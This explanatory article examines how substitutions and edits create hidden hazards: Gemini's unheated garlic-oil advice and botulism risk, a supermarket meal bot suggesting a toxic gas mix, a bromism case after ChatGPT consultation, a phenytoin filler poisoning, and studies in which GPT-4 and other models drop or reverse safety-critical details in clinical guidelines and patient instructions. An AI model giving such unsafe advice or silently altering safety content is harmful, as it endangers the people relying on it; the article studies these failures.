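In June 2024, a Reddit user described asking Google's Gemini how to put garlic into olive oil for a salad dressing without heating it. The user followed the answer and saw tiny bubbles rising in the jar after three or four days. On day seven, a Google search turned up the link with botulism. NEWS.am's *Why you can't blindly trust AI* (2024) retold the story as a narrow escape, but the story is based on the user's own post. The news reports mention no laboratory test of the jar, and they disagree on details such as how the user learned of the danger. Basic Tutorials' *Google Gemini* says the user found out by asking the AI again.

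Many microbes give off gas, so bubbles do not prove that toxin was present. Solomon and Kautter's jars took 15 days at 35°C to become toxic when they started with one spore per gram, and this jar had stood for only seven days. A more heavily contaminated jar could become toxic sooner, so the user was right to be alarmed. The oil could still have been unsafe without bubbles.

Ordinary heating would not make the recipe safe, because destroying the spores takes about three minutes at 121°C under pressure, and the water in garlic normally boils at about 100°C. In one of the two American home-made cases, the cook had heated the garlic in oil, but not enough to kill the spores. Oil on its own can get hotter than 121°C, but Nummer and colleagues found no scientifically validated home method that relies on this. Restoring the boiling step repaired the kidney bean recipe, but here an editor would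 have to add something else, such as acid, constant refrigeration with a short deadline, or an instruction to eat the dressing immediately.

According to Basic Tutorials, the German technology outlet t3n also asked ChatGPT how to make garlic oil without heat, and ChatGPT advised against it. One answer from each system is not enough to compare them, and Google and OpenAI have released several generations of models since then.

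### What a list of ingredients can block

A more widely reported failure in 2023 involved the Savey Meal-bot, which the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE built on GPT-3.5 to suggest recipes using whatever food shoppers typed in. When Liam Hehir, a political commentator, entered water, bleach and ammonia, it suggested mixing them into an "aromatic water mix". Several reports identified the resulting gas as chlorine, but the Australian broadcaster SBS correctly identified it as chloramine, which is also toxic. Other users then got recipes containing ant poison and turpentine.

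Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) reported that the website already had a disclaimer that no human reviewed the recipes and that they might not be "suitable for consumption". The company then replaced the box for typing in food with a fixed list for shoppers to choose from. The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes* adds that ChatGPT, running on the same GPT-3.5, refused Hehir's combination. The supermarket's software evidently lacked a safeguard available elsewhere.

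A fixed list is a good defence against bleach, which doesn't belong in any recipe, and the people who typed it in knew it was poisonous. The Gemini user had no idea that anything was wrong with combining two ordinary foods, garlic and oil. A fixed list wouldn't have helped, because any useful supermarket list would include both.

Another recipe generator, DishGen, has a check that is closer to what garlic oil needs. It displays a short error message instead of a recipe when the ingredients could form a toxic combination, such as the components of chlorine gas, according to Michigan Public's *AI can generate recipes that can be deadly* (2024). But a ban on combining garlic and oil would also block many ordinary recipes, since garlic fried in oil and eaten hot is safe. A useful rule would have to consider what happens after cooking, including whether the garlic stays under the oil, whether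 it contains enough acid, and how warm the jar is and for how many days, none of which is in an ingredient list.

### Why canning recipes are hard to edit

Home canning carries a risk from the same bacterium and allows even less improvisation. Home-canned vegetables are the most common cause of botulism outbreaks in the United States, according to Colorado State University Extension's *Botulism*. *Notes from the Field* (Bergeron, Latash and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 case in New York, with no AI involved, in which a small substitution caused botulism. After a family's freezer broke down, one of the women, who was new to canning, tried to save some frozen peas by using them in place of the peaches in a boiling-water recipe for preserves. Three women ate the peas in a potato salad. All three needed mechanical ventilation, and they survived after 34 to 54 days in intensive care.

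The acid in the peaches made the peach recipe safe, although there was no reason to list it as an ingredient. Boiling water kills ordinary bacteria, and the acid keeps any surviving *C. botulinum* spores from growing. Peas have too little acid for this, so the heat must kill the spores too.

Canners measure how fast spores die with a D-value, the time at a given temperature that kills nine out of ten. For the most heat-resistant *C. botulinum* spores, it is about 0.2 minutes at 121°C. If a jar starts with N₀ spores, the number left after t minutes is:

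N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Three minutes at 121°C therefore reduces the number by a factor of 10¹⁵. As a rule of thumb, D increases tenfold for every 10°C drop in temperature. At 100°C, D would be about 25 minutes, and the same reduction would take more than six hours. This is why vegetables need a pressure canner, a sealed pot in which water gets much hotter than 100°C.

The woman also followed some correct advice. After the jars cooled, she checked the seals, found that one jar of peas hadn't sealed, and put it in the refrigerator. US Department of Agriculture (USDA) guidelines allow this if people eat the food within several days, but only when the canner has processed the jar properly. The safety of this later step depended on pressure canning, which had never happened.

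Even a switch to larger jars can cause similar trouble. The centre is usually the last part to heat up, and in thick food the heating time grows roughly with the square of the distance the heat must travel. A jar of the same shape with twice the volume is about 26% wider and taller, so its centre needs around 59% more time. An editor that doubles the ingredients and moves them to the larger jar, but copies the old processing time, may leave the middle underheated. Doubling the time because the volume has doubled may happen to heat the food for long enough, but it has no better basis than copying the old time.

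A thin liquid circulates as it warms and carries heat to the centre. Adding flour or starch slows that movement, and so does packing the vegetables more tightly. A request for a thicker sauce can therefore make the processing time too short, even if no number in the recipe changes.

Someone adjusting a recipe for flavour can easily make it less acidic. The USDA's canning guide includes marinated peppers, marinated mushrooms and a pickled bean salad, all of which contain oil and rely on added vinegar or lemon juice. Nummer and colleagues also cite Australian advice to use no more than three parts vegetable to one part vinegar by weight before adding oil, which gives about 1% acetic acid and a pH below 4.6. For example, 300 g of vegetables and 100 g of vinegar at 4% strength contain 4 g of acid in 400 g of food, or 1%. If someone finds this too sour and halves the vinegar, 2 g of acid remain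 in 350 g, or just under 0.6%. The recipe no longer follows the advice, and someone judging by taste would choose this less safe version.

Shortening the processing time has the most direct effect. At a D-value of 0.2 minutes, each minute removed at 121°C leaves 100,000 times as many surviving spores. A tested recipe includes a safety margin but does not give its size, and the cook may already have used some of it by choosing a larger jar.

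### Who may change a commercial process

US regulators do not leave such changes to a manufacturer's judgement. Their canned food rules date from 1973 and followed investigations into botulism deaths. The rules cover two groups of food that contain enough water for bacteria to grow. Low-acid canned foods have a pH above 4.6 and depend on heat for safety. Acidified foods are naturally low in acid, but the manufacturer has added enough acid to lower the pH to 4.6 or below.

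In both cases a qualified process authority must establish the process. For peas, the process specifies the time and temperature for a particular product in a particular container. For an acidified food, it also includes a limit on acidity. The manufacturer registers with the FDA and files the process. If a batch misses one of the limits, the manufacturer must reprocess the food, destroy it, or have a process authority evaluate it.

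The rules for low-acid canned food also require a company to get confirmation from a qualified authority that a new process is adequate before it deliberately shortens the time, lowers the temperature, changes the formula or uses another container. People at home ask AI editors to make much the same changes. When existing data are not enough to show whether a process is adequate, a laboratory can run a challenge test, in which it adds the organism to the food and checks whether it grows, as Solomon and Kautter did with garlic.

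Home cooks have no process authority to consult, so they depend on tested recipes. An AI editor can find one that matches the cook's jars and vegetables. If none exists, it can suggest freezing the food, but it has no sound basis for calculating a new processing time.

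## Substitutions that seemed equivalent: bromide for table salt and lactose in phenytoin capsules

Peas and peaches taste so different that a cook might have questioned swapping them. Sodium bromide is a much closer match for table salt (sodium chloride). Bromine sits just below chlorine in the periodic table, and their ions, bromide and chloride, carry the same charge and are similar in size. After consulting ChatGPT, a 60-year-old man in Seattle replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and ended up in hospital with psychosis.

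### Three months of sodium bromide

The man had no psychiatric history when he came to an emergency department, worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that his physical examination was normal and that he at first denied taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating. He was very thirsty but suspicious of any water staff offered him. After he tried to escape, the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic.

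As he improved, he told them about other recent symptoms, including acne, insomnia, fatigue and slightly unsteady movement. He also said he had read about the harms of table salt and was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to cut chloride from his diet instead, and he bought sodium bromide online.

His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3 mg per litre). He spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors tapered him off the antipsychotic before he went home, and he was still stable two weeks later. He also lacked vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate after a very restrictive vegetarian diet, but the doctors attributed the psychosis to bromism (bromide poisoning).

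Bromide even passed for chloride in the laboratory. The hospital measured chloride with an electrode that also responds to large amounts of bromide. It gave a reading of 126 mmol/L, above the normal range of 98 to 108, so a man who had been avoiding chloride appeared to have too much of it. The clue was the anion gap, a sum that doctors use to check whether the charged particles in a blood sample balance:

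sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The result is normally positive. A large negative value suggested that the chloride reading was false. After ruling out other explanations, the doctors and the poison control service concluded that bromide was the cause.

The resemblance also explains much of the harm. Chloride takes part in the brain's electrical activity by passing through channels in nerve cells. Bromide can pass through the same channels and disrupt that activity, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Doctors once made use of this effect, and in the early 20th century many over-the-counter medicines for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide salts. Bromism may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions at the time. US regulators removed bromide from such medicines between 1975 and 1989. People still use sodium bromide to clean pools and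 hot tubs, and vets give it to epileptic dogs, according to Al-Sibai's *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself*. A language model's training text therefore probably includes many settings in which bromide is a sensible suggestion.

### What ChatGPT may have told him

The doctors never saw the conversation, but from the dates they think the man used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both now many generations old. They write that the answer he read presented bromide as a replacement for chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The man may have remembered this qualification from his reading, or the doctors may have added it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* attributes it to the doctors.

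If the man told ChatGPT that he wanted to change his diet and it proposed sodium bromide, the suggestion was unsafe. But he may have asked only what can replace chloride, which sounds like a chemistry question. The answer could then have been correct for a laboratory or a hot tub, and he misapplied it to food. If the answer also mentioned cleaning, he had some notice that it was not about eating.

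The doctors tried to find out by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. Its response included bromide and noted that context matters. It gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, as they presume a medical professional would have done. Al-Sibai describes a similar attempt by the news site 404 Media, in which ChatGPT listed sodium bromide and asked for more context but again gave no warning.

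Both attempts used a question that didn't mention food, so they show only that ChatGPT would name bromide to someone who hadn't said they planned to eat it. It is therefore plausible that an answer meant for another use was misapplied to food, but ChatGPT may still have suggested bromide for eating. A one-line warning would have been worthwhile in either case, since a chemist could simply ignore it.

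Some retellings make the evidence look firmer than it is. *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap. It also says the doctors' test question was about removing chloride from the diet, but Eichenberger and colleagues mention no diet in that question. Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT's salt-free diet* says only that the bot "allegedly" suggested the swap.

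When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which instruct users not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. The spokesperson added that OpenAI trains its products to prompt users to seek such advice. A reader cannot learn from general terms, or from the disclaimer on the New Zealand supermarket's recipe site, which part of an answer is dangerous.

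A recipe makes it clearer to an AI editor that someone will eat the result than a bare question about chloride does to a chatbot. But the user has to supply the recipe, and this man wanted to change the salt in everything he ate, not just in one dish.

### A filler that held back the drug

Bromides were also an early treatment for epilepsy, until better drugs replaced them. One was phenytoin, which came into use in 1938. A history from the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE) quotes an early verdict that phenytoin controlled major seizures better than bromides did. Thirty years later, phenytoin caused an accidental mass poisoning that did not involve AI.

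In 1968, people with epilepsy in Brisbane, Australia, began to show signs of phenytoin poisoning, which typically include unsteadiness, slurred speech and jerky eye movements. Tyrer and colleagues described the episode in *Outbreak of anticonvulsant intoxication in an Australian city* (British Medical Journal, 1970). The patients were taking a brand of capsule whose manufacturer had replaced the calcium sulphate filler with lactose. The amount of phenytoin in each capsule had not changed.

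A filler gives bulk to a dose that would otherwise be too small to handle. Pharmacists call fillers, binders and lubricants excipients, or inactive ingredients, and they can make up about 90% of a medicine, according to *Evaluation of Excipient Risk in BCS Class I and III Biowaivers*. Anyone who thought of them as inactive would have expected the medicine to work the same after replacing calcium sulphate with lactose.

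Calcium sulphate had been reducing the amount of phenytoin that patients absorbed. *Are Excipients Inert?* (Silva, Davies and Löbenberg, 2018) summarises the research that established this. In 1972, Bochner and colleagues found that almost 25% of the phenytoin in the old capsules had changed its solubility before anyone swallowed it. They also recovered phenytoin from patients' faeces, which confirmed that some of the drug was not being absorbed. When lactose replaced calcium sulphate, much more phenytoin reached the blood.

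Bochner and colleagues suspected that calcium had combined with phenytoin to form a less soluble salt. Silva and colleagues tested this more than 40 years later. They mixed dry phenytoin sodium with calcium sulphate, kept the mixture at 40°C for at least three days, and detected no heat from a reaction. After they added water, the mixture gave off heat and crystals formed on the glass. In a separate experiment, they added dissolved calcium to a phenytoin solution and identified the solid that formed as phenytoin.

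The interaction therefore seems to need water. Silva and colleagues could not determine whether the old capsules had absorbed moisture and carbon dioxide from the air during storage or the two ingredients had reacted in the patient's gut. They also date the change of filler to the early 1960s, which conflicts with the 1970 report and is probably too early to explain an outbreak that began in 1968.

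### How an unchanged dose became an overdose

Neuvonen (1979), in *Bioavailability of phenytoin*, warned that even small changes in the drug's absorption can have serious consequences, for two reasons. First, the liver enzymes that remove phenytoin are close to their full capacity at ordinary doses. With many drugs, absorbing a third more raises the level in the blood by about a third, but with phenytoin the level can rise by more than that. Second, the range between too little and too much is narrow, about 10 to 20 mg per litre of blood serum.

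A standard equation shows how this works. Once the level in the blood has settled, the body removes as much phenytoin each day as it absorbs, and the concentration C is:

C = Km × R / (Vmax − R)

R is the amount absorbed per day, Vmax is the most the body can remove per day, and Km is the concentration at which the body removes half that maximum. As R approaches Vmax, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and C rises steeply.

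An imaginary patient has a Vmax of 450 mg per day and a Km of 5 mg/L, and is prescribed 400 mg per day. If the patient absorbs 300 mg per day from the old capsules, C is 5 × 300 / 150, or 10 mg/L, at the bottom of the intended range. If the patient absorbs all 400 mg from the new capsules, C is 5 × 400 / 50, or 40 mg/L, twice the top of the range. Absorbing a third more of the drug quadruples its concentration.

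Real cases can be more extreme. In *Multiple drug interactions with phenytoin*, Birkett, Graham and colleagues describe a woman who was severely poisoned when her phenytoin concentration rose about tenfold after a 30% dose increase. Her case was unusual because she had chronic alcoholism and had recently stopped taking a drug that slows the removal of phenytoin.

The danger came from combining the new filler with doses that doctors had worked out on the old one. Lactose did not itself make the capsules defective, since a doctor who started the imaginary patient on them could have prescribed 300 mg a day and reached the same 10 mg/L. In hazard analysis terms, the prescription was a downstream step whose safety depended on an ingredient that neither doctor nor patient had any reason to think about.

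### Equivalent for what?

A claim that two items are equivalent is incomplete without a stated purpose. Each pair below is a good match for one purpose and a poor match for another.

| Original and substitute | Equivalent for | Not equivalent for |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride and sodium bromide | Some uses in chemistry and cleaning | Eating |
| Calcium sulphate and lactose | Filling a capsule | The amount of phenytoin that reaches the blood |
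| Two brands of phenytoin | The average blood level in a group | The blood level of a particular patient |
| Canning salt and kosher salt | Pickling, if the cook weighs the salt | Pickling, if the cook measures it by the spoonful |

The row on brands comes from a study by some of the doctors who had investigated the Brisbane outbreak. In *Blood Phenytoin Concentrations Produced by Ingestion of Three Different Phenytoin Preparations*, Appleton, Eadie and colleagues gave patients three brands in turn and compared the resulting blood levels. The brands were generally equivalent, but not for every patient. Regulators' bioequivalence tests, which check that two products deliver a drug to the blood in much the same way, can miss such individual differences because they compare averages.

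Even a formal test can miss an important difference between fillers. Silva and colleagues made phenytoin capsules with each filler and measured how quickly the drug dissolved in 900 mL of water at body temperature. The FDA treats two products as similar if f2, a statistic that compares their dissolution curves, is between 50 and 100. The calcium sulphate and lactose capsules scored 52, so they passed as similar, although the same change of filler had poisoned people in Brisbane. Capsules stored in a damp cupboard might have scored differently, and the large volume of water in the test may also have kept crystals from forming.

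Lactose also reacted with phenytoin sodium in water, forming a brown substance in which Silva and colleagues could detect no phenytoin. They cite an earlier study in which people who took phenytoin sodium with milk, which contains both lactose and calcium, absorbed about 46% less than those who took it with water. Other studies found no such problem when the milk was part of a meal or when the capsules contained a different form of phenytoin. Canada's database had no reports of harm from this combination between 1965 and 2017, so the practical risk may be small. Still, an editor could easily change "take with a glass of water" to "take with a glass of milk" for someone with a sensitive stomach, because the substitution looks harmless.

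Phenytoin is unusually sensitive to changes in excipients, but such changes can matter for other medicines too. *A review of the differences and similarities between generic drugs* mentions a patient who took branded furosemide without trouble but had an allergic reaction to an excipient in a generic version. *Microbiome-aware oral drug delivery* (2026) cites laboratory screening in which several common additives blocked transporters that move drugs across the gut wall.

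A safe substitute therefore has to preserve everything the original did, including effects that nobody listed or intended. Calcium sulphate, for example, reduced phenytoin absorption, though nobody added it for that purpose. If the substitute can't preserve an effect, someone has to adjust whatever depended on it, as doctors could have done by lowering the phenytoin dose. The substitute also must not add a new hazard. Sodium bromide failed both requirements because it could not perform chloride's functions in the body and was toxic.

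### Whether asking about purpose would have helped

Asking what a substitute is for before suggesting one might well have helped in the bromide case. If ChatGPT had taken the man's request for a chemistry question, the reply "for my food" would have given it a reason to warn him. If he had already mentioned his diet, asking again would have added nothing, and he needed a model that could identify bromide as toxic and warn him. The question also needs to come before the suggestion. In 404 Media's test, ChatGPT asked for context only after it had listed sodium bromide, when a reader could already have left to buy it. Researchers have since tested how often models ask such questions.

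Checking what chloride does in the body would have been more reliable, whatever the man had typed. Live Science notes in its report on the case that the body needs chloride to maintain healthy blood volume and blood pressure. This is a reason not to eliminate chloride from the diet at all, as well as a reason not to replace it with bromide. A useful reply could then have suggested eating less salt, which would have addressed his original worry about its effects on health.

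Asking what the calcium sulphate was for would not have protected patients taking the phenytoin capsules. The correct answer was that it filled the capsule, and lactose does that too. A HAZOP analyst would have done a little better by asking what happens if the filler is something other than calcium sulphate, but before the outbreak probably nobody knew. Patients and their doctors could not have supplied the answer in conversation, because finding it required measuring phenytoin in the blood of people who had changed capsules.

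In 2018, Pfizer changed the fillers in Dilantin, its brand of phenytoin, in New Zealand. It added lactose to the 30 mg capsules and used a ready-made mixture of sucrose and maize starch in both the 30 mg and 100 mg capsules. The new formula passed its bioequivalence test, but the company still advised doctors to check blood levels of phenytoin 7 to 10 days after the change and adjust the dose if necessary.

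By April 2019, the national monitoring centre had received reports of three patients who had seizures after the change, having gone a long time without any, according to Medsafe's *Phenytoin (Dilantin) capsules formulation change* (2019). Their phenytoin levels were low, whereas in Brisbane the levels had been too high. One had a seizure before the blood test, and another had declined the test. The third was tested after four days and given a higher dose, but still had a life-threatening seizure. Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator, sees the small number of reports as a sign that monitoring works. With 3,855 people on the 100 mg capsules alone, it may also mean that the change made little difference to most of them, or that doctors did not report every problem. Three reports also can't prove that the new filler caused the seizures.

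An AI editor can't test a patient's blood, but it can avoid hiding a substitution. Suppose someone asks for a simpler version of a relative's medication list, and the editor changes "Dilantin" to "phenytoin". The drug's name is correct, but Medsafe advises against changing brands where possible. A carer using the new list could accept another manufacturer's capsules without realising that anything had changed or that the doctor might want a blood test.

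## GPT-4 rewrites hospital guidelines for injectable medicines

Nurses who give injectable medicines often have to dissolve a powder, dilute it and run it into a vein at the right speed, and they rely on written guidelines for this. Confusing guidelines contribute to medication errors, so hospitals have good reason to simplify them. A University of Bath study has both the original guidelines and GPT-4's versions, whereas nobody has the conversation that preceded the bromide poisoning.

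Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, took 20 guidelines from the NHS Injectable Medicines Guide, an online reference used mainly by nurses. They told GPT-4 to make the guidelines clearer without altering their content. Three intensive care pharmacists then independently compared the new versions with the originals across 153 subsections, up to nine per guideline, on topics such as dilution, adverse effects and expiry.

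### What the pharmacists found

At least one pharmacist found a clinically relevant omission in 30 of the 153 subsections (20%), an addition in 7 (5%) and a change of meaning in 18 (12%). A subsection can have more than one of these problems, so between 30 and 55 subsections had at least one. The pharmacists found none in the remaining 64% to 80%.

In a few cases GPT-4 omitted the contents of a whole subsection, such as the one on extravasation (when a drug leaks out of the vein into the surrounding tissue). Other omissions were single details, such as the information for one of several doses.

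The edits that changed the meaning were often small. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) became "hypertension" (high blood pressure). If the word named an adverse effect, a nurse would watch for the opposite of what the drug does. "mg/mL" became "mg", which turns a concentration into an amount, so a maximum concentration of 10 mg/mL would read as a maximum of 10 mg. GPT-4 also made some possible adverse effects sound probable and some safety warnings milder.

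The problems clustered in the guidelines for amiodarone, amoxicillin, furosemide and propofol. Only the guidelines for levetiracetam and paracetamol had none. Jones and colleagues found no pattern that would have predicted this. Amoxicillin is an ordinary antibiotic, so a hospital couldn't safely check only the guidelines that look difficult.

### An instruction to remove the bag sizes

The researchers' own prompt caused some of the omissions. They had misread a recommendation from earlier research and told GPT-4 to "remove information about the size of the bags". Six of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions from dilution subsections concerned a missing infusion bag volume.

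The volume determines how strong the infusion is. Adding 500 mg of a drug to a 100 mL bag gives about 5 mg/mL, but adding it to a 500 mL bag gives about 1 mg/mL. The size of the bag, like the size of a canning jar, is a condition for safe use that looks like a packaging detail. GPT-4 was following the prompt when it removed this condition, and a pharmacist with expertise in intravenous medicines had helped write that prompt.

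This mistake explains only part of the omission rate, because six comments can account for at most six of the 30 subsections, and fewer if two pharmacists commented on the same one. The prompts had also caused problems earlier. The team began with writing advice meant for human authors, who would probably have recognised the exceptions to the stricter rules. GPT-4 applied those rules too widely, leaving out some material and adding other material.

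### What one reviewer would catch

A hospital that used GPT-4 in this way might ask one pharmacist to check each new version. The Bath results can be used to estimate how much that pharmacist would find, because Jones and colleagues report how many pharmacists flagged each subsection. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Problem | Flagged by one pharmacist | Flagged by two | Flagged by all three | Total | Average found by one reviewer | Average found by a pair |
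|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 14 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 18 | 25.3 |
| Addition | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Change of meaning | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 6.7 | 12.7 |

The three pharmacists raised 14 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 54 flags for omissions, or 18 each on average, so a lone reviewer would miss an average of 12 of the 30. Changes of meaning are harder to spot. The pharmacists raised 20 flags for these, or about 7 each, so a lone reviewer would miss about 11 of the 18. Adding a second reviewer helps a good deal, because a random pair has a two in three chance of catching a problem that only one of the three pharmacists noticed, but the pair would still miss about five changes of meaning.

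These figures are accurate only if every flag marks a real error, and some flags may only be disagreements. Whether a revised sentence makes an adverse effect sound "probable" depends partly on the reader, and the study had no further step to resolve disagreements. If many of the flags raised by only one reviewer were mistaken, GPT-4 made fewer errors than the totals suggest, and a single reviewer would catch a larger share of them. In *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on the study, Nelson and Wright (2026) take these lone flags as a sign that many of the problems were subtle.

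At least some of the missed changes were real errors, such as "hypertension" in place of "hypotension" and a missing "/mL". The three pharmacists never all flagged the same change of meaning, so at least one of them must have read the subsection containing each error without marking it as a change. They were experienced specialists who knew the aims of the study, so a busy colleague doing a routine check could easily do worse.

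The pharmacists rarely flagged the same changes of meaning. When one flagged a change, each of the others had only a 10% chance of flagging the same subsection. For omissions, the chance was 59%, presumably because a missing paragraph is easier to notice than a wrong syllable. The reported agreement on changes of meaning was nevertheless 0.92 on Gwet's AC, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. That figure also counts agreement that nothing is wrong, and all three pharmacists saw no change of meaning in 135 of the 153 subsections.

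### Why a similarity score barely moves

Jones and colleagues also compared the texts automatically, using BERTScore. BERT is an early language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, which depend on the word and its context. BERTScore takes each word in one text, finds the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

Here m is the number of words, and each s is the similarity between one word and its best match, where 1 is a perfect match. The software repeats the calculation in the other direction and combines the two results.

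Suppose an editor changes one word in a 300-word guideline, replacing "hypotension" with "hypertension", and BERT gives the two words a similarity of 0.8. If the other 299 words match perfectly, the score is 299.8 / 300, or 0.999. Even with a similarity of 0, the score would be 0.997. In practice, the new word would also slightly change the numbers for its neighbours, but changing one word in 300 would have little effect on the average.

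Words with opposite meanings also tend to get similar numbers, because people use them in the same kinds of sentence. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) describes this problem in translation, where replacing a word with its opposite can leave the score high. The score can also stay high when figures differ widely. In an example from *FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, two sentences whose percentages differed by 0.44 points scored 0.964, while two whose percentages differed by 36 points scored 0.976, as if they were the closer match. A tenfold error in a dose could go undetected for the same reason.

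Harmless edits can lower BERTScore more than dangerous ones. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested this with reports on spine scans. Reversing a negation, which changed a finding from absent to present or vice versa, lowered the score by 6.6%, the same as a harmless paraphrase. Superficial changes to the structure lowered it by 11.5%. In *CTest-Metric* (2026), which used reports on CT scans, inserting several errors into a report lowered BERTScore by only about 0.02, while a measure designed for radiology reports fell by about 0.6.

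The Bath guidelines scored between 0.88 and 0.96, with an average of 0.92, which Jones and colleagues describe as a high degree of similarity. They compare this with an average of 0.815 between two professional translations of the same sentence. That benchmark is easy to exceed, because an editor keeps many of the original words, while two translators choose different words throughout.

The similarity scores also poorly predicted where the problems were. Amiodarone scored 0.95, near the top, although it was one of the four drugs in which problems were concentrated, while levetiracetam scored only 0.92 and had none. The team knew that GPT-4 could not calculate the score, but the prompts required a similarity above 0.9 in the hope of keeping its rewrites close to the originals. Three guidelines still scored below 0.9.

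Jones and colleagues suggest that future systems calculate the score with separate software and reject any text that scores below a set limit. On their data, a limit of 0.9 would have rejected the guidelines for furosemide, phenytoin and vancomycin but accepted those for amiodarone, amoxicillin and propofol, which were three of the four worst. A very low score may still be a useful warning that a section is missing, but a high score does not rule out a reversed word.

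### The gain in readability

The hospital would gain slightly easier text by taking these risks. The SMOG grade uses the numbers of sentences and long words to estimate how many years of education a reader needs. GPT-4's versions averaged 12.0 and the originals 12.3, a statistically significant difference. Human authors had also revised the same guidelines between 2019 and 2024, following new advice on clear writing. Their versions averaged 11.8, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's average. Grades from a second formula, Flesch-Kincaid, did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

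The pharmacists were more positive. They made 60 overall comparisons and found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 26, the original easier in 11, and the two equal in 23. They liked the bullet points and concise wording of GPT-4's version, but noted that it was sometimes concise because information was missing.

A readability formula can reward exactly that. The SMOG grade is:

grade = 1.043 × √(30 × long words / sentences) + 3.13

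A text with 30 sentences and 75 long words (words of at least three syllables) has a grade of 12.16. If an editor deletes one sentence that contains six of the long words, perhaps a warning full of medical terms, the grade falls to 11.94. That drop is about two-thirds of GPT-4's average improvement. Swapping "hypotension" and "hypertension" doesn't change the grade, because each has four syllables.

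The formulas can also miss real improvements. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI and clinic letters, describes a study in which ChatGPT's simplified letters scored no better than the originals on most formulas. But 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the treatment plan at 4.3 out of 5 with the simplified letters and 2.8 with the originals.

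User testing is a slower alternative, in which people try to find and use information in a draft and the writers revise whatever caused difficulty. Two other guidelines, for aminophylline and voriconazole, had already gone through it. GPT-4 rewrote the untested originals, with these results:

| SMOG grade | Original | GPT-4 | User-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aminophylline | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Voriconazole | 11.9 | 10.9 | 10.6 |

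Two guidelines are a very small sample. An earlier trial is stronger evidence for user testing, because user-tested guidelines led to a 2.5-fold increase in error-free intravenous administration. Nobody has measured whether nurses make fewer errors with GPT-4's versions.

The pharmacists did not check the human authors' revisions for omissions or changes of meaning, so the study cannot show whether people revising the same guidelines would have made fewer of these errors than GPT-4. Jones and colleagues think user testing carries a lower risk of unintended changes, which is plausible, but they did not test it here.

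### Simplified summaries and instructions for patients

A nurse who reads "hypertension" may know enough about the drug to suspect a mistake. Patients are usually less likely to notice one in the instructions they take home from hospital. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Mistral NeMo, to write such instructions from hospital records. The model wrote new text rather than editing existing text, but they compared its instructions with those physicians had written for the same patients.

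In one case, the physician had told the patient to "stop taking Atenolol 100 mg daily (we started Metoprolol instead)". The model's version correctly mentioned the new metoprolol but left out the instruction to stop atenolol, so a constraint the physician had stated became hidden. Both drugs are beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, and a patient who still had atenolol at home could reasonably take both.

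This came from the better of two versions of the model, which the team had trained with a detailed 587-word instruction. The other version, trained with a 21-word instruction, left out all of the patient's medication changes. The better version had an average BERTScore of 87%, and Alqahtani and colleagues conclude from this that it captured medical meaning correctly. In their safety review, however, two physicians judged only 16 of its 40 outputs safe as written, 22 safe after minor changes and two (5%) unsafe. The weaker version's BERTScore was only eight points lower, at 79%, but the physicians judged 34 of its 40 outputs (85%) unsafe.

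High average ratings from people can hide dangerous instructions too. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026), 62 health professionals in Brazil wrote prescriptions in a simulated records system and then judged the instructions that a model added. GPT-4's instructions had a median score of 88 out of 100, but in 15 of 66 evaluations (23%), the professional thought the text could lead to incorrect use of the medicine.

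The team also gave a smaller model, Llama 3.1, the official patient leaflets to consult. With the leaflets, the number of vague or contradictory instructions fell from 23 to 11 of 66, but the number that could lead to incorrect use stayed at 19. In this small sample, the leaflets apparently made the model's instructions more specific but no safer.

The Brazilian professionals, like the Bath pharmacists, disagreed with one another. Their scores were nearly identical for some combinations of scenario and model, but for one the standard deviation was 86% of the average. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in the model's text, which depended on the prescription each professional wrote.

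Another way to reduce omissions is to give the model less text at a time. Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, had GPT-4o simplify 20 German cardiology summaries, first whole and then section by section. Twelve physicians supplied 60 ratings of each set. They agreed that the text was complete in 78% of ratings for the whole-document versions and 92% for the section-by-section versions, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They agreed that it was harmless in 83% and 88% of ratings, respectively. But the median length rose from 287 words in the originals to 866 in the section-by-section versions. Patients may not finish a text three times as long, which would limit the benefit of its completeness.

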